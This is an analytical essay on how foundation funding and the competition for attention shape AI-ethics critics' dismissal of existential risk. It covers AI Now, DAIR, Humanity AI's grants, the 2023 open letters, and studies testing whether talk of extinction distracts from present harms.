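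Since mid-2022 AI Now has operated independently and taken no money from companies. It says its funding "in general" supports its broad aims and is not tied to specific projects, but there are fairly large exceptions. Ford's 2017 grant paid for one post, and in 2026 MacArthur gave $2 million for work on national security and AI. Such grants clearly influence what an institute studies, even when the funder has no say over the findings.

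Crawford had dismissed warnings about superintelligent machines before AI Now existed. In a June 2016 essay for the New York Times, written while she worked for Microsoft, she called them a distraction from the inequality that AI might already be making worse. The essay came before the grants from Luminate and Ford, so they cannot have given her this opinion, but its date does not rule out influence from Microsoft. When she and Whittaker launched the institute the next year, they talked about insurance, policing and jail. AI Now's current statement of aims focuses on commercial surveillance, the power of a few companies and their lack of accountability to the public. Most of that work could continue unchanged if its researchers became convinced that extinction was a serious danger.

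The Intercept's article offers a theory of what the companies wanted from their funding. Its author, Rodrigo Ochigame, had spent 14 months in an AI ethics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He distinguishes three possible responses to a controversial product: no law, a mild law that requires technical adjustments, and a law that restricts or bans the product. He argues that companies promoted "ethical AI" because it led researchers towards the first two. In his best example, Microsoft lobbied for milder legislation that would require bias tests for facial recognition while several cities were banning the technology's use.

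On Ochigame's theory, a company donor would reward an institute for recommending bias tests instead of bans, and would not need its opinion on extinction. AI Now does not fit the theory well. In its 2023 report, as InfluenceWatch summarises it, the institute called for companies to prove that their products do no harm and for stronger methods than audits. But AI Now had stopped taking company money the year before, so a defender of the theory could reply that the institute spoke more freely without those donors. Ochigame also claims that most well-funded work on ethical AI matched the industry's agenda, but he relies on his own experience and gives no count.

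### Gebru, Google and the founding of DAIR

Gebru formed her opinion of existential risk before she worked at Google or founded her institute. In December 2016, as a doctoral student, she wrote a Facebook post about a large machine learning conference she had just attended in Barcelona. "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world", she wrote (Metz, 2021, *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?*). She was worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the A.I. community" at a time of hype and intense demand for its members.

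She later became co-leader of Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 she, Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a survey of the known problems of large language models, which Google was starting to use in its search engine. The title refers to a program that strings words together by likelihood, without reference to meaning. Google's head of research had encouraged her to think about the drawbacks of these models, but a manager then ordered her to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of several members of her team.

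Gebru told Google she would leave unless it met certain conditions. Google treated this as a resignation and ended her employment immediately. On 2 December 2020 she announced on Twitter that Google had "immediately fired" her, as Tech Brew recalled in *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). The two sides still disagree about whether she resigned, but they agree that the dispute began with the paper. The Debrief's *The Question that Got Google's Timnit Gebru Fired* asked at the time whether a company could effectively question its own products.

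She lost her senior post at one of the richest laboratories in the world over the episode. Two weeks later she told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had not had time to take in what had happened and would "probably fall apart at some point". She was more worried about her team and about whether Google would retaliate against her supporters. Thousands of employees and academics signed a letter in her defence. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised in a memo to staff and acknowledged that her departure had made some of them question their place at the company (SiliconANGLE, 2021).

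The benefits came a year later, on 2 December 2021, when Gebru launched DAIR with $3.7 million from foundations. She was now director of her own institute and far better known than before. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) names Ford, MacArthur, the Kapor Center and the Open Society foundation as its funders, and SiliconANGLE also lists Rockefeller. Tech Brew reported that Gebru hoped to earn some income from consulting eventually.

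In the autumn of 2020, Timnit Gebru could not have known that foundations would offer her an institute, so it should not be treated as the reward she was aiming for. Few researchers who fall out with their employer over a paper get anything like it. An unknown researcher at Google would have learned mainly that criticizing an important product could put their job at risk. Extinction had nothing to do with the dispute or the funding. Google objected to a paper on the faults of existing language models, and the foundations in effect hired someone who had spent years studying bias.

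The launch announcement is unusually good evidence of what the funders wanted, because four of their leaders used it to explain why they were funding the institute. They mentioned racism, discrimination in jobs and housing, accountability, and people whom the AI field had excluded, but not superhuman machines. Only Gebru raised that idea, saying that AI "has been elevated to a superhuman level", which made people think it was inevitable and beyond their control.

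Her post saying she was not worried came five years before DAIR's funding, and Metz's article quoting it appeared nine months before the institute opened. The timing therefore makes it fairly clear that the foundations did not give her that opinion.

But the post covers only part of her present position. In it she said that she was not worried about machines taking over. She put forward her theory that companies use talk of extinction to escape regulation long after 2016. DAIR's announcement also says that its funders had "long supported" people in the field, including Gebru, so the 2021 grants were probably not her first contact with foundation money.

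The date of the post also affects how much weight to give her judgement. In 2016 she had no institute to maintain, but she was judging systems that could recognise pictures and play Go. By October 2026, when she again called the claims overblown, she had seen far more capable systems and was running an organisation that depended on foundations which prefer to fund work on other harms. Her later judgement is more up to date, but a reader has more reason to ask whether her position would make it hard for her to change her mind.

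Gebru thinks that funding shapes research. At the launch of her lab, she criticised "the incentive structures in industry and elite academic institutions", as The Next Web reported in *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021). The same reasoning applies to foundations, although they do not sell the products their grantees examine.

### Humanity AI and its first grants

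In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI and committed $500 million to it over five years. The members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. According to *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), an Associated Press report published by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, they aim to reduce the influence that AI's wealthy developers have over the technology. Members must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, culture and the humanities, work and the economy, and security.

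The $500 million covers both "aligned" grants that each foundation makes itself and a pooled fund that another charity, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, manages for the members. The MacArthur Foundation said the pool would start making grants in 2026.

The headline figure of more than $18 million for the first pooled grants can easily mislead, because it includes $10 million for an open call that had not yet begun. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for each of ten organisations and $3 million for a project called AI Civics, which add up to $8 million. The Mellon Foundation's announcement of the same title, dated 12 May 2026, gives the same total but omits one of the ten organisations, the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, so the grants it lists add up to only $7.5 million.

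MacArthur had already announced eight aligned grants of its own in February, in *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. Humanity AI's members have also given the three institutes money outside the pool. Ford's grant to AI Now, recorded in *AI Now Institute Inc*, covered one year and ended in August 2026. Its grant to DAIR, recorded in *Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, pays for a cooperative of companies that make language technology for speakers of African languages. MacArthur's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records 22 months of general support.

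| Institute | Funder and date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | Ford, November 2025 | $1,015,000 | General support and strengthening the institute |
| AI Now | MacArthur, February 2026 | $2,000,000 | National security and AI |
| AI Now | Humanity AI pool, May 2026 | $500,000 | Policy research on labour, climate and government |
| Data & Society | MacArthur, 2024 | $1,400,000 | General support for three years |
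| Data & Society | MacArthur, February 2026 | $500,000 | Civic engagement and public conversations about AI |
| Data & Society | Humanity AI pool, May 2026 | $3,000,000 | AI Civics |
| DAIR | Ford, July 2025 | $1,000,000 | African-language technology |
| DAIR | MacArthur, 2025 | $800,000 | General support |
| DAIR | Humanity AI pool, May 2026 | $500,000 | Research with communities |

The three institutes received or will lead the spending of half of the first $8 million. Most of that half is the grant for AI Civics, which Data & Society runs with the Digital Public Library of America and which begins with public meetings in libraries. The grants in the table total about $10.7 million over different periods, which is a lot of money for organisations of this size. All of it came from Ford, MacArthur or the coalition's shared pool. An institute could replace one dissatisfied foundation more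 easily than several coalition partners that lost interest at once.

Several members of Humanity AI got their money from the technology industry. Omidyar made his fortune at eBay, the Packard money came from Hewlett-Packard, and Mozilla has long depended on Google's payments for search traffic from its browser. The Siegel Family Endowment belongs to David Siegel, who co-founded the hedge fund Two Sigma. According to The Intercept, he once privately proposed that search and social media companies regulate themselves. His endowment is now a member of Humanity AI, which wants to reduce developers' influence, so a donor's past opinions don't reliably predict what the money will fund.

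Humanity AI had smaller predecessors. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, based at MIT and Harvard, gave about $23 million to 39 recipients between 2017 and 2022, according to the Knight Foundation's *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (2022). The Intercept described it as a $27 million fund and reported that most of the money came from Omidyar and Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who sat on Microsoft's board. The initiative supported AI Now in its early years, and an associated fund was still on Data & Society's list of donors in 2024. Partners in a similar European venture have announced a joint pledge in the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

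Not all joint giving on AI goes to critics. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that in July 2025 the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help people such as public defenders and parole officers. A total for "philanthropy on AI" that included this pledge would consist mostly of money for building AI.

### Comparing the money on each side

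Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long been among the largest funders of research on catastrophic AI risk. Almeida (2026), in *AI Ethics Grants*, a blog post for a company that helps people find grants, lists Humanity AI's $500 million alongside $40 million from a single Open Philanthropy call for proposals. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that the critics of existential risk now have far more money than the people who worry about it.

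| Sum | Source of the money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Ten foundations in Humanity AI | A promise for five years, across all five priority areas |
| $10 million | MacArthur alone | Eight aligned grants announced in February 2026 |
| $8 million | Humanity AI's pool | The first round, in May 2026 |
| About $23 million | Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | Grants to 39 recipients, 2017–2022 |
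| €10 million | 18 European funding partners | A joint pledge |
| $40 million | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | One call for proposals |

The $40 million was for a single Open Philanthropy call for applications, so it is not a yearly total. A yearly total would have to include Open Philanthropy's many other grants, and would depend on whether work on biological weapons or cyberattacks counts as AI safety. The call was also for technical research on AI safety, so the money hardly belongs in a count of funding for AI ethics. Other donors, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also pay for work on catastrophic risk.

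The $500 million is a promise, and it covers subjects as far from this dispute as the protection of artists' copyright and the use of AI in schools. The first pooled round and MacArthur's aligned grants together come to $18 million, of which AI Now, Data & Society and DAIR received or will lead the spending of $6.5 million. The $18 million leaves out the other members' aligned grants, which would raise it, perhaps by a great deal. Humanity AI's promised yearly average is two and a half times Open Philanthropy's single call, while the announced grants come to less than half of that call, and neither ratio is a fair comparison of the two camps.

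A fair comparison of the two sides' funding would use the same calendar year for every funder, count money paid rather than promised, and include only grants for research or campaigning on the dangers of AI. The exact ratio may not matter much to a scholar deciding what to say, though, because both sides have wealthy donors. A researcher at AI Now who became convinced that extinction was likely might lose some support among her present funders, but other foundations exist largely to pay people with that conviction. She would therefore have some financial reason both to stay where she is and to move.

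### What the foundations reward

Humanity AI's five areas do not explicitly include existential risk, and the closest is security. MacArthur's examples of that area are driverless cars and automated loan decisions. The Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) describes it as dealing with AI security risks in critical sectors such as climate and energy. A study of how an AI system might bring down a country's electricity supply would fit Omidyar's description easily but MacArthur's examples only loosely. A foundation that wanted to exclude catastrophic risk would presumably have chosen narrower wording. MacArthur uses the word "existential" in its standard description of itself, but in reference to climate change.

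The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, has funded both AI safety work and Data & Society. According to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, it gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which leading scientists have jointly warned that people could lose control of AI. It also gave Data & Society $750,000 in 2023, according to *Data & Society Research Institute*. The 2026 safety grant and the Data & Society grant came from the same funding area, for democracy, rights and governance, so at least one member of Humanity AI sees no contradiction in funding both.

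These sums are small relative to Packard's wealth, and one foundation may not be typical. The evidence of interest in catastrophic risk is weaker for the pool's recipients. The Partnership on AI received $500,000. DeepMind, whose chief executive signed the 2023 warning about extinction, helped found it along with other technology companies, but DeepMind's membership is weak evidence of what the organisation believes. AI Now's $2 million for national security could pay for research on very large disasters, and its staff includes a senior adviser on safety and security. But national security also covers surveillance and military contracts, which AI Now would study anyway.

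The closest any of the funders comes to paying people to attack the idea of existential risk is in MacArthur's February 2026 announcement. The foundation wrote that Humanity AI is designed to shape public conversations and make sure people understand that "Silicon Valley's vision for AI is not inevitable". The money therefore pays for a message as well as a subject. The Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* similarly describes the planned open call as one for "alternative trajectories".

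But a campaigner who wants to halt the development of superintelligence because it might kill everyone would agree that the industry's plans are not inevitable, since a pause would otherwise make no sense. This message conflicts with the claim that AI will arrive whatever anyone does, which is as common among enthusiasts as among pessimists. The message would suit both a scholar who thinks that companies exaggerate the power of their products and someone who thinks that those products are powerful enough that they should be stopped.

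Most of the grants in the table have no obvious connection with extinction. Language software for speakers of African languages, for example, is just as valuable if the risk of extinction is high, unless extinction comes very soon. DAIR describes its work as uncovering the harms of current AI systems and designing better ones. Specialising in this way leaves researchers free to hold any view about extinction. General support gives an institute even more freedom, because it can pay for work that criticises concern about existential risk or for a study that takes the risk seriously.

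The institutes could feel pressure when their grants come up for renewal. Ford's last recorded grant to AI Now ran for only a year, and DAIR's general support from MacArthur for less than two, so the institutes have to reapply often. A director may reasonably guess that a report on rogue machines would disappoint a programme officer who cares about workers' rights, and she might act on that guess even if it is wrong. To settle whether it is right, an institute would have to begin treating extinction as a serious concern and then ask the same foundations for more money. Packard's grants do not settle it, because Packard funded a separate safety organisation and did not have to decide whether to keep funding a critic who had changed her mind.

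There is better evidence that the foundations selected scholars who already held these views. Gebru and Crawford had both stated their views in 2016, before the foundation grants to their institutes. Funders also later used language similar to Gebru's. In her 2021 announcement, Gebru said that the harms of AI were preventable and complained that people had come to see the technology as inevitable. In 2025 MacArthur's record of its grant described DAIR as resting on the belief that "AI is not inevitable, its harms are preventable". The head of the Omidyar Network said "There are no inevitabilities" when launching Humanity AI that year. Foundations often take such descriptions from applications, and Gebru was not the only person with this idea. But if anyone was repeating someone else's words, it seems more likely to have been the funders.

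The foundations openly choose people who already have an audience. Ford said in its announcement that each recipient of the first pooled grants has "already established the deep ability to shape the conversation on AI". AI Now's leaders, for example, were advising the US Federal Trade Commission in 2021, years before Humanity AI existed. The grants give such people more staff and more time to speak, so how often the public hears from them is a poor guide to how many scholars agree with them.

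Choosing grants by subject may have a slower effect that no announcement would record. Institutes hire people to do the work they have money for, so one with grants for work on hiring software, libraries and language technology will employ few people to study whether an AI system could escape human control. Its staff may continue to think the danger is remote mainly because none of them has had a reason to examine the newest evidence closely. Nobody has told them what to think, and the foundations may never have considered the question. Modest grants for one sceptical researcher at each institute to study loss of control, with a promise to publish whatever they found, would cost less than the $3 million for AI Civics.

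## The open letters of 2023 and the competition for attention

In the spring of 2023, two short public letters put the dangers of AI on front pages around the world. Many AI ethics scholars replied that the letters were drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. If they were right, their own field was losing attention too, so they had a stake in the dispute. Researchers have since tested their claim on members of the public, but hardly at all on legislators, editors or funders.

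### The letters and four replies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, dated its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* 22 March 2023 and published it about a week later. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, and the count later passed 31,000. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

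The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May and is one sentence long. Its signatories call reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The organisers explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted experts to know how many others shared that concern. The statement was therefore an attempt to change an incentive, because a researcher who had feared ridicule for talking about extinction could now point to a list of famous names. In their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers also mentioned immediate risks such as misinformation, and asked governments to address the risk of extinction as well.

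The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that had led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. This gave Gebru and her co-authors a particular reason to object. On 31 March, in a statement published by DAIR (2023), they accused the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype" and listed three harms that the letter left out: companies exploiting workers and taking data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. But they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify AI-made images, which they had put forward themselves two years earlier.

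They also wrote that decisions about AI should not be left to academics "who are largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". This charge applies to the critics' own colleagues as much as to the signatories, since Abdalla and Abdalla had found that company grants were as common among AI ethics faculty as among AI faculty generally. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI" (the Future of Life Institute). She worked for Hugging Face, which had its own business reasons to oppose limits on powerful models.

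FAccT's executive committee took a milder position in a statement on AI harms and policy, published during the June 2023 conference in Chicago, a few weeks after the extinction statement. The committee welcomed the growing calls for AI to serve the public interest, pointed out that the field had long anticipated harmful effects, and asked for "sound policy based on the years of research that has focused on this topic". The text does not mention extinction. More than 150 people signed at first, including two former White House advisers, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. The list later grew to over 250.

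Gebru and staff of AI Now and Data & Society signed the statement, as did Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that people may be unable to control very advanced AI. The signatories were claiming standing, since they told policymakers that the necessary expertise already existed and that they had it. They were not dismissing existential risk, since both Gebru and Yampolskiy could sign.

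*Nature*'s editors were blunter that month. In an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", they concluded that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a later discussion of the editorial). They argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to build AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. They said it also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

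The longest reply came from bioethics. In *AI and the falling sky*, published in the Journal of Medical Ethics, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that people give the risk of extinction too much weight because it makes good headlines. They call it inconsistent to halt AI because of that risk while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections, which they think are at least as likely to threaten humanity. They also say that technology leaders who guide public debate on AI ethics have a conflict of interest. Yet they end by partly accommodating the concern about extinction, recommending an approach that "takes X-Risk seriously alongside other urgent ethics concerns".

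### The distraction argument

All four replies call for more attention to present harms, and three of them argue that talk of existential risk takes attention away from them. This argument has three premises.

1. The public, journalists, legislators and funders have limited attention.
2. Attention to existential risk comes at the expense of attention to harms that AI causes now.
3. The loss is large enough to matter.

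Attention is limited overall, but attention to AI can still grow, since a newspaper can drop a story about football to make room for two about AI. Häggström illustrates the possibilities with a simple model of two neighbouring fields. Suppose that existential risk gains ten units of attention. If the total for all of AI's dangers is fixed, present harms lose ten. If the total grows by four, they lose six, and if it grows by fourteen, they gain four. The disagreement is about whether the letters drew more new attention to AI's dangers than existential risk took up.

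*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards and colleagues, gave the clearest account of how the loss might happen. It argued that people and institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so everyone ends up looking at the same thing. Richards later argued that politicians remember only a few items from any briefing, and that extinction is bound to be one of them, filling a place that could have gone to a warning against using biased models to decide on mortgages. On this account the loss can be severe even if total interest in AI grows, because the number of items a politician remembers does not grow with it.

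The premises also do not show that anyone should talk less about extinction unless the risk is too small to deserve the attention it takes. Häggström treats this as the core of the dispute. He argues that if existential risk is a ghost story, any time spent on it is wasted, and if it is real, efforts to silence discussion of it are dangerous. The distraction argument therefore cannot replace an argument about how large the risk is, although its supporters often use it that way.

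Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a more political version of the argument, in which talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy and press for self-regulation, turns public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist. They find little evidence that it has any of these effects. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives also dominated policy on tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks.

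Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. This legislative example is weaker now, because the following year he signed a law on catastrophic risk from the largest models. That does not prove the critics right, since a state can pass laws on both kinds of danger. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real, for instance when one group of regulators wants companies to clean biased training data and another thinks this does nothing against the worst dangers.

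### Why the argument describes a stake

When present harms get less attention, people who work in AI ethics get fewer calls from reporters, fewer invitations to testify and perhaps fewer grants. Readers can therefore see the conflict of interest in the argument itself, without looking up who funds the critics.

The critics' interest in funding and attention does not make their argument false. A doctor who says that a new heart clinic is taking money from her emergency ward has an obvious interest, but she also knows the ward best. People whose work is being neglected are often the first to notice. But the critics' certainty is weak evidence, because their interest would give them reason to suspect a loss whether or not one had occurred.

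How much a critic has at stake depends on what they think is being neglected. Richards and colleagues mostly worried that AI would crowd out climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They work on AI and neuroscience, so they would gain little from more attention to those other risks, though AI researchers have other reasons to want fears of AI to fade. Jecker and colleagues name drug-resistant infections and AI's benefits for medicine among the neglected subjects, and both are close to a bioethicist's work. They declared no competing interests, as authors normally do when they have no relevant financial ties. But their own definition of competing interests includes professional relationships and other non-financial interests, and by that standard almost everyone in the dispute has a conflict to declare.

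Häggström noticed that the accusation of stealing attention came mostly from ethicists. He had expected safety researchers to make it too, but found only an occasional remark. Existential risk was getting more of the front pages in 2023, and people who are getting the attention seldom complain about how it is distributed. He does not credit his own side with better manners. The two fields' temperaments would be easier to compare in a year when present harms had the headlines instead of extinction.

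Several people who have examined the argument have the opposite stake. Häggström places himself on the safety side. Swoboda and six colleagues wrote another of the analyses, and one of the seven works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Grunewald, who assembled the first systematic evidence, works on AI governance and has said he is closer to the camp concerned with existential risk. All three analyses conclude that the critics' fears are unproven or overstated. The most useful evidence is therefore data that readers can check for themselves.

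### Grunewald's five kinds of evidence

Grunewald (2023) looked at what happened to present harms in the months after the letters.

He pointed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, elections and workers' rights since the spring.

Grunewald then used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 people, organisations and subjects on the ethics side. For ten of them, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, rose with interest in existential risk, by 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and for "AI ethics" by 0.1.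 The pattern is suggestive, since a critic and a campaign group gained while two subjects lost. The estimates allow for general interest in AI, which drives both kinds of search, but they assume that the two have no other common cause, which Grunewald thought unlikely. People also search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Several ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, with sudden jumps for Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan. Foundations continued to fund critics' institutes. Lastly, Grunewald compared the debate with environmentalism, where few people accuse climate campaigners of distracting from the loss of birds and habitats. He was unsure what to conclude from this, because hardly any environmentalists care about present damage but dismiss future damage, as some AI ethicists do.

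Häggström reads the results as pointing "quite clearly" to a substantial net gain for AI ethics in 2023, though he warns that they cannot establish causes. ChatGPT's release a few months before the letters raised interest in everything connected with AI, and only the search estimates include an attempt to adjust for this. AI ethics might have gained even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Grants take months to arrange, so money awarded in August 2023 may reflect decisions that foundations made before the letters. The evidence does rule out the collapse in attention that some of the angrier complaints implied.

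### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Experiments avoid the problem of ChatGPT because they compare people who differ only in what they have just read. Häggström mentions an early one by Friedrich (2023), in which people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling AI ethics problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three much larger experiments. Hoes and Gilardi are political scientists at the University of Zurich, and neither obviously belongs to either camp.

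The researchers recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines shown to each group would differ in subject but not in tone.

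Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk. The P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses at once. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

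| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
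| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Six of the seven effects on concern about immediate harm were also positive, whereas most would have been negative if the headlines had distracted people from it. The exception was in the second experiment, where people rated immediate harms as less serious by 0.42 points, about a twentieth of the scale. That effect narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. It disappeared in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them about every kind of harm. But the third experiment had no British participants, so it cannot rule out an effect confined to Britain.

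There is not much evidence of a spillover either. The only clear increase in concern about immediate harms came in the first experiment, with a question that Hoes and Gilardi later decided had mixed up likelihood and seriousness. A few headlines about extinction probably leave concern about present harms roughly unchanged. People in every group thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

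The design limits what the experiments can show about attention, because a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas an editor who puts one story on the front page has to move another. Some questions did ask people to rank dangers, which is closer to a real choice, but the published test of distraction relies on the separate ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also little exposure compared with the coverage of 2023. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

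*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group, which suggests that warnings about extinction never held the public's interest very well. The paper was meant to help campaigners, and its advice gives people who fear extinction a reason to talk about present harms. That would move attention in the opposite direction from the one the critics describe.

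### What nobody has measured

The critics can reasonably reply that public concern about present harms can hold steady even as legislation and funding shift toward existential risk. For example, voters might worry about biased software as much as ever while a parliamentary committee spends its limited time on rogue AI.

Neither Grunewald nor Hoes and Gilardi measured how legislators divide their time, how grant panels choose between applications, or how much newsroom space each subject gets. Grunewald counted laws and grants that appeared, but such a count cannot show which ones failed to appear. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas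 leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". Andrés Domínguez Hernández also signed FAccT's 2023 statement, so this argument too comes from a participant in the dispute.

Much of the missing research would be easy to do. Legislatures publish transcripts of their hearings, and a researcher could use them to count the minutes spent on each kind of harm before and after May 2023. Newspaper archives would allow a similar count of front-page stories. Grant panels would be harder to study because funders rarely publish rejected applications. Until someone does this research, both sides are guessing about how the institutions that matter most divide their attention.

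Critics also sought legislators' attention. In October 2023 Human Rights Watch (2023) and 86 other organisations urged Congress to put AI's current effects at the centre of any law and to consult the communities affected. This was ordinary lobbying, and it makes sense only if the organisers believed they could regain legislators' attention.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

The British government published an agenda for its AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, so the summit is a fair test of the critics' reply. The first day had four round tables on risk, one each on misuse of the most advanced systems, unpredictable leaps in their abilities, loss of human control, and the effects of AI on society, including democracy, human rights and fairness. The first three topics mainly concern the safety field, and AI ethics shared the fourth round table with several other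 subjects.

The organisers said in advance that they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle those better. This is partly reasonable, because a country can regulate hiring software by itself but gains little from restraining dangerous systems if others go on building them. However, the government also conceded the critics' point about the agenda, because it chose to leave most present harms to somebody else.

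The summit distracted from present harms only if the time would otherwise have gone to them, which is doubtful. Existential risk took up most of the summit, but fear of very powerful AI was the reason for holding it, and without that fear there would probably have been no summit and no round table on fairness. A better case for distraction would involve the displacement of existing work, such as a regulator moving its staff from discrimination to loss of control, or a bill on automated decisions losing its place to one on advanced models. Some money and staff did go to the government safety institutes that followed the summit, but how much this took away from work on fairness is a separate question.

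The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park also drew attention to present harms. Biden signed his executive order two days before the summit opened. On the first day, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, gave a speech in London in which she asked whether losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm is not an existential threat to an old man. Her speech would probably have had a smaller audience in an ordinary week. The same day, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

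The Paris summit of February 2025 offers another test of whether talk of extinction had kept present harms off the agenda. The organisers dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. Present harms did return to some extent, since work and public-interest AI were two of the five themes. But the new US vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and many of the headlines were about commercial investment. Much of the attention that extinction had received went to people who wanted less regulation of any kind, which did little to help the critics.

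### What attention rewards

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that feeds on the hype it attacks. Critics who do this accept a company's account of what its product can do, but respond with dread instead of wonder. The company gets confirmation that its product is powerful, and the critics become authorities on something that will change the world rather than on mediocre software. Vinsel noted that academics had been winning grants this way for decades, with one emerging technology after another.

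An ethicist who wanted to seem important could engage in criti-hype by agreeing that AI might end civilisation and offering to help prevent it. Gebru and her co-authors declined to do this. In their DAIR statement, they criticised language that "inflates the capabilities of automated systems" and treated the systems as products that companies should answer for. FAccT's statement takes neither approach. It describes the field's research as relevant to AI "of all levels of complexity and capability", so its signatories could be useful whether or not the companies are exaggerating.

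Vinsel's charge applies only when the claims are hype. A critic who believed a company's claims in 2021 and turned out to be right was forecasting. The label doesn't help anyone tell beforehand which critics are forecasting and which are repeating hype, and a scholar who calls every large claim hype will eventually dismiss a true one.

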